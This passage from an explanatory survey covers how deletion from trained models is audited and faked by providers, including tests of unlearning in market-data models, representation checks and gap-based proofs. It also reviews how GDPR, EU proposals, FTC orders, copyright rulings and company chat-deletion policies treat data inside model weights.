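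Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, measured how often this happens. A company that trains on licensed market data may have to stop using them when the licence expires. Ye trained models to rank about 480 large American companies by how much their share prices would fluctuate over the next five days. Retraining such a model takes only 3 to 18 minutes, so Ye could produce 3,200 pairs, each with an original model trained on five years of data and one retrained without part of them. They cover five architectures and 320 different settings, with ten random seeds for each. The audit compares the losses of the two groups on the deleted year:

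separation = (average loss of retrained models − average loss of original models) / standard deviation across seeds

If the losses are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 16% of models at a separation of 2. In the 100 settings Ye audited, the separation ranged from −0.4 to 14.0, and it was below 2 in 17% of them. It was large when the deleted year was 2020, the year of the Covid crash, which the models had memorised most. It was often small for calm years, which resemble the years around them. Every deletion was perfect because the second model never saw the deleted year, but an auditor could hardly have confirmed this for the calm years. A negative result is therefore inconclusive unless the auditor shows that the test would have detected the data if they were still there.

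Testing the same models on more data may not make the result more precise. Ye's models make predictions for hundreds of companies every day, but these share the same market conditions, and predictions for neighbouring days overlap. In the median case, treating them as independent made the evidence look 1.9 times as strong as it was. An auditor who wants a more precise answer has to train more models with new seeds. Single predictions are even weaker evidence, because the original model fitted a given deleted item better than its retrained partner did at most 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

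Ye's retrained models also show that unlearning shouldn't aim to make a model fail on the deleted data. One model retrained without 2020 still predicted that year with a rank correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the original. An unlearning method that pushes predictions for the deleted year towards random noise moved them away from the retrained model's result, and at its strongest settings it lowered the correlation on later data from 0.49 to 0.42. Correctly deleting 2020 improved the later forecasts of all three architectures that beat a standard benchmark.

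Only one of twelve combinations of method and architecture stayed close to the retrained model in all four test years. It stopped at a fixed loss that happened to fall between the losses of the original and retrained models, so a developer would have had to retrain the model to know that this loss was the right one.

An auditor also has to know what the deletion was meant to cover. A single day in March 2020 can be part of the period a model predicts, part of the 64-day history it uses for a later prediction, or part of a derived statistic. It may also have influenced the developer's choice of settings. When Ye removed the histories as well as the predicted periods, the deletion covered about 25% more training items, and the measured memorisation of 2020 in one architecture fell from 0.527 to 0.375. Two auditors who define the deletion differently could therefore measure different amounts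 of memorisation for the same year.

### A provider who fakes the outputs

The tests so far depend on the auditor being able to trust the model's answers, but the provider controls those answers and can change them without removing any data. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two ways of deceiving an auditor like this for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*.

When a deletion request covers a whole class, the provider retrains only the last layer, so that the model's answers for that class become almost random. If the request covers individual pictures, the provider leaves the weights unchanged and adds a filter that recognises those pictures. For each one, the filter returns an answer that the model once gave for an unseen picture of the same class.

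Zhou and colleagues tried these deceptions on three output-based checks: accuracy on the deleted data, LiRA, and a test that compares the model's answers before and after unlearning. The deceptions passed 97.0% of the time when the request was to delete classes and 97.7% when it was to delete individual pictures. A better statistic would not solve the problem, because the provider would still supply the numbers used to calculate it.

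They propose comparing the representations in the original and unlearned models instead. For each deleted picture, the auditor takes four measures:

- how far the set of active units has changed
- how far the whole pattern of activations has turned in a new direction
- how many of the picture's nearest neighbours, among a fixed set of other pictures, are different
- how much less closely the picture now sits among others of its class

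The auditor computes the same measures for an equal number of retained pictures, because any update to a model shifts its representations somewhat. The model passes if at least two measures changed clearly more for the deleted pictures than for groups formed at random from all the pictures.

This check accepted 98.9% of genuine class deletions and 94.9% of genuine deletions of individual pictures, averaged over six unlearning methods and three datasets. It rejected at least 99.5% of the deceptions. It also rejected most models that had only been trained further on the supposedly deleted pictures, so a change in representations is not enough to pass. But when the provider removed only three quarters of the requested data, the check still accepted the result 84% of the time for classes and 65% for individual pictures.

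The auditor needs to run both models on the deleted pictures and read their activations, but doesn't need the weights or gradients. Zhou and colleagues assume that the software reports these activations accurately. A provider who controls the software could fake them as easily as the models' answers, so the auditor would have to run the models independently or rely on trusted hardware. A provider could also train a model to pass the test. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would take a lot of resources, because the provider doesn't know the exact threshold and would have to imitate several changes at once. Song and colleagues' work on language models gives reason for caution, because training against an internal score lowered the score, but more of the knowledge came back after relearning.

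### Evidence for the owner and clues for others

A provider who has honestly unlearned some data may want to prove it to the person who asked. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, study this for language models and find that the proof can conflict with that person's privacy. They compute a gap for each text:

gap = average over its tokens of (log-probability in the original model − log-probability in the unlearned model)

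If the gap is large for the deleted texts and near zero for the retained ones, the provider can show the owner that the model has changed only on their data. But outsiders may also notice the change. If the model gives strange answers about one person and normal ones about everybody else, a stranger can work out that the person's data were once in the training set and that someone asked for their removal. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors, and no method managed to give clear evidence, protect privacy, forget well and preserve other knowledge all at once.

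Their solution has two stages. The first, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further until the gap on the deleted texts is about 6, which makes each token in them roughly 400 times less probable than in the original model. This produces clear evidence but makes the deletion easier for outsiders to detect. For one method, the outsider's advantage rose from 0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is certainty.

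The second stage, GapVeil, hides the difference. The original model drafts every answer, and the unlearned model only checks the drafts. If the gap for a draft is too large, the system rejects it and has the original model write another without the words that caused the gap. With this filter, the outsider's advantage was between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods. On a set of news articles where the deleted and retained texts overlapped a lot, the filter blocked many legitimate answers, and the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

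This system only suppresses the deleted data, because the original model still writes the answers. The provider also computes the gap, so the owner has to trust the provider's result. A large gap shows only that the second model differs from the first on these texts, which GapWiden trains it to do. A model retrained without the texts might still predict many of them fairly well. Tiwary and colleagues warn that somebody who obtained the weights could use the gap to extract the deleted data, so the method is unsuitable for models that anyone can download.

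Retraining avoids most of this conflict if the original model had memorised the data. The retrained model then gives the deleted texts a clearly lower probability than the original did, and the provider can show this difference to the owner. An outsider who sees only the new model finds nothing unusual, but one who kept the old model's answers can still compare them with the new ones. If the original had memorised little, as with Ye's calm years, honest retraining leaves almost no difference in probability, so the provider can't use it to demonstrate the deletion.

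## What the law asks of a model trained on deleted data

Data protection laws let people have records about them erased, but most were written before large language models and don't mention weights. Whether a company must also change a trained model depends mainly on whether its weights count as personal data. Regulators disagree, and courts have given different answers to a similar question in copyright law.

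### When weights count as personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, sets out the limits of this right in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds, such as having withdrawn consent, successfully objected to the use of the data, or shown that the use was unlawful. A company can still refuse on five grounds, including freedom of expression, scientific research, a legal duty to keep the data and the defence of legal claims.

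The article covers only personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this definition to models. Some models are built to give out personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, and these always count. In other models, training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, so authorities have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

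- that somebody could extract the person's data from the model itself
- that somebody could obtain the data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident

The test takes into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including unintended access to the weights. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only a company's employees can access.

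Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into small pieces and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, people can demand erasure or correction of a system's inputs and outputs, but not of the model itself. The authority also concluded that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

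Hamburg's argument about small pieces is weak, because a compressed file also stores text without containing readable sentences. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even if its technical form hides the connection. Models can also reproduce some training texts word for word. But Hamburg's view is more plausible for a text that a model saw once, since Banaei and colleagues could detect only a small share of such texts.

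The EDPB's test also differs from the standard researchers use. Exact unlearning requires that a deleted record have no remaining influence, while the EDPB asks whether anyone could realistically extract personal data from the model. A record can influence the weights without leaving any personal data to extract, and it is then doubtful that Article 17 requires the company to change the model for that person. Even exact unlearning may not satisfy the EDPB, because the model could still contain the person's data if other records hold the same facts.

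California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amends the state's consumer privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. This is close to the EDPB's view, since both depend on what somebody can get out of the model. But the amendment doesn't explain how a company should delete information from weights. The state's right to deletion also covers only information a business collected from the person making the request, and the law excludes much publicly available information. The law may therefore help someone whose chats a company used for training more than someone whose details came from a public website.

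### What European authorities can order

If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can act even if nobody has asked for erasure. According to the European Data Protection Board, the authority can fine the company, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the company to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any order has to be proportionate, so the authority may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider that the company could fix the problem by retraining.

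The cost of retraining therefore matters legally as well as technically. A company that used SISA could offer to retrain one shard, while a company with a single large model might have to argue that a full training run would be disproportionate. The opinion doesn't specify what cost would be disproportionate, or whether an approximate method with no proved bound would be enough.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) mentions unlearning in a list of extra safeguards. Companies often justify training by their "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but has to be weighed against people's rights. The safeguards could help a company justify training on this basis. One is to let people report personal data that a model has memorised, so that the company can try unlearning techniques. Another is to use methods after training that "remove or suppress" personal data.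 Since these measures go beyond the law's minimum, a company can't conclude from the list that suppression alone satisfies Article 17. A simpler suggestion is to wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object while erasing the record is still enough.

Someone else may be using the model by the time an authority finds a violation. The EDPB says that a company adopting another developer's model should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, and the unlawful training doesn't make that operation unlawful. The authority can still act against the original developer. Asserting that a model is anonymous isn't enough, and evidence from unlearned language models suggests that the claim would often be hard to support,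 at least for models with public weights.

Many organisations struggle to delete ordinary records. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations responded. The EDPB rates overall compliance as average and describes seven recurring problems, none specific to trained models. Some organisations wait for old back-ups to be overwritten. Others hide part of a name or replace it with a code, then keep the data and call it anonymised, but this does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it.

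### A proposal to remove or block

The EU is considering a rule that explicitly mentions data inside models. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, and concerns sensitive data, such as health information, that end up in a training set although the developer tried to keep them out. Under the European Commission's proposed wording, reproduced in a Council of European Dentists document (CED, 2026), a developer who finds such data in a dataset or a model must remove them. If that would take disproportionate effort, the developer must instead prevent the model from using the data to produce outputs and keep the data from third parties.

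The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, a February 2026 draft from the body that represents the member states, gives removing memorised data as an example of disproportionate effort when the developer would have to re-engineer the model to do it. The same draft says a model may retain personal data, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view.

Under the rule, a developer could suppress data instead of removing it, but only if the data was sensitive and the developer had tried to avoid it. An output filter might be enough for a model that people use through a company's own service, but probably not for one that anyone can download, because users can switch the filter off. Changing the weights to suppress the data may not be enough either, since users could bring the data back with a relearning attack.

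The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position keeps this approach of removing or blocking and adds an Article 88bis, which would let developers rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI. People would keep their right to object. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

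The member states had changed their minds about legitimate interest. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they had rejected an article on it in their draft. The privacy authorities also saw no need for the article. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* quotes their argument that Opinion 28/2024 had already confirmed that developers can use this legal basis. The campaign group noyb objects more strongly in *AI* (2026), arguing that the article would in effect assume that companies' interests outweigh people's rights, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply.

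That disagreement matters for erasure because a successful objection is one of the grounds in Article 17. If the law makes training easier to justify, people may find it harder to show that a company used their data unlawfully, and may have to rely more on objecting.

The member states dropped the Commission's proposal to amend the definition of personal data, which could have narrowed the right to erasure further. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, strongly opposed the amendment (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the existing definition would stay.

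### Orders to delete whole models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly made companies delete models as well as data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, an early example, covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. The table lists some later orders.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
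|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition, and keeping photos after people closed their accounts | Those photos, face data used without consent, and models developed with users' photos or videos |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The children's data and any algorithms derived from them |
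| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition in shops that wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters | The images and any algorithms or other products developed from them |
| Avast, 2024 | Selling browsing data after promising to protect users' privacy | Browsing data passed to a subsidiary, and products or algorithms derived from them |

Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand further reports and interview staff. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images and anything developed from them.

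Deleting the whole model avoids the most difficult technical problem, which is showing that the influence of particular records has been removed from the weights. It also takes away what the company gained from breaking the law. A sworn statement that the model has been deleted is a different kind of evidence from the proofs and tests in the previous two sections. It makes lying risky but doesn't reveal a hidden copy. The Everalbum order applied to models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so it could arguably cover a model distilled from one trained on that data.

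These were fairly specialised systems, and the FTC was responding to violations by the company rather than to individual erasure requests. Ordering the deletion of a general language model because of one person's records would be a much bigger step, and the EDPB's proportionality test makes this unlikely in Europe too.

### Whether weights contain a copy

Copyright law raises a similar question, because an author can object to copies of a work. Two courts considered it within a week of each other in November 2025.

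The music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. The lyrics were too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence. The regional court ruled that the models had memorised them, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the weights hold only numbers. An exception for text and data mining allows copying works to analyse them, but in the court's view it doesn't cover lasting copies in a model. The ruling was open to appeal.

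The High Court in London ruled largely against the picture agency Getty Images in its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures. Getty later received permission to appeal that holding.

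The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich case concerned lyrics that the models could reproduce, while Getty's argument didn't depend on showing that the weights held its pictures. Both results fit the evidence on memorisation, which shows that models store some works nearly word for word but retain little specific to many others. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, an output filter may not remedy an infringement, because the copy in the weights would remain. The developer would then need to retrain the model or find a way to remove the work.

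### What happens to a deleted conversation

People who chat with an AI system may reasonably expect that deleting a conversation also undoes any training on it. As of 2025, the leading companies did not promise this in their policies.

- **OpenAI** said that it removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or has to keep it for legal or security reasons. Turning off the training setting affected only new conversations.
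- **Anthropic** said that it would not use a deleted conversation in future training. If a user withdrew permission for training, the data would stay in models that had already been trained and in training that had already begun.
- **Google** said that it could keep Gemini conversations that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even after the user deleted them.

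Under these policies, a conversation's influence lasts until the company stops using the models trained on it, and perhaps longer if the company used those models to train new ones. If the EDPB is right, this could fall short of Article 17 whenever somebody can extract personal data from the conversation out of a model. Such extraction is probably rare for a conversation that appeared only once in training, and the person whose data it is would find it hard to prove.

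### Erasing data while keeping evidence

The law sometimes requires a company to keep records that users want deleted. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by news publishers. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The GDPR's exception for legal claims is meant for situations like this, although a foreign court order doesn't automatically satisfy it.

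The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. They must keep automatic logs of its operation for at least six months. As KIberblick notes, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed some of the Act's deadlines.

A provider can often meet both the Act's record-keeping duties and the duty to erase by writing a description of the dataset that doesn't identify anyone and then erasing the records. The Act requires the documentation to describe the training data, including their origin, selection and main characteristics, but it doesn't require a provider to keep every training example for ten years. Where data protection law sets a shorter retention period for logs, that period applies.

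The more serious conflict is between deleting data and verifying the deletion. An auditor who tests a model for traces of deleted pictures needs the pictures. One who compares the model before and after unlearning also needs the old weights, which still contain whatever the company was supposed to remove. A log of the original training lists the deleted records too. A company that erases everything promptly may therefore be unable to show later that it did so, although the EDPB recommends that companies be able to show this.

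Retraining from scratch reduces this problem. The log of the new run contains only retained data, so the company can keep the log and let an auditor repeat the run. The company then needs only enough information about the deleted record to show that it isn't in the retained data. An approximate correction is harder to document this way because it starts from the old weights, which an auditor would need to repeat it.

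A company can store the hash of a deleted record to identify the record later without keeping it. But an ordinary hash may not protect the person. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so anyone who holds the hash of one can recover the number within about 17 minutes, using a computer that hashes ten million a second. A company that keeps such a hash has replaced the data with a code, and may not have erased the data in the legal sense.

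Adding a long random string, called a salt, to the record before hashing prevents anyone without the salt from testing guesses against the hash. The company could give the salt to the person who asked for deletion and erase its own copy. The person could later use the record and salt to prove that the original dataset contained the record. If an auditor needs the record itself, the person could supply it, or an independent third party could hold it under restricted access and erase it after a fixed period.

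If the company erases the salt, it can no longer recognise a web page it agreed to delete when it collects that page again. To keep the page out of future training, it would need a list to check new data against, and any list that can do this reliably also lets the company test whether a particular person's record was on it. A hash also matches only an exact copy, so a page with one changed word would go undetected.
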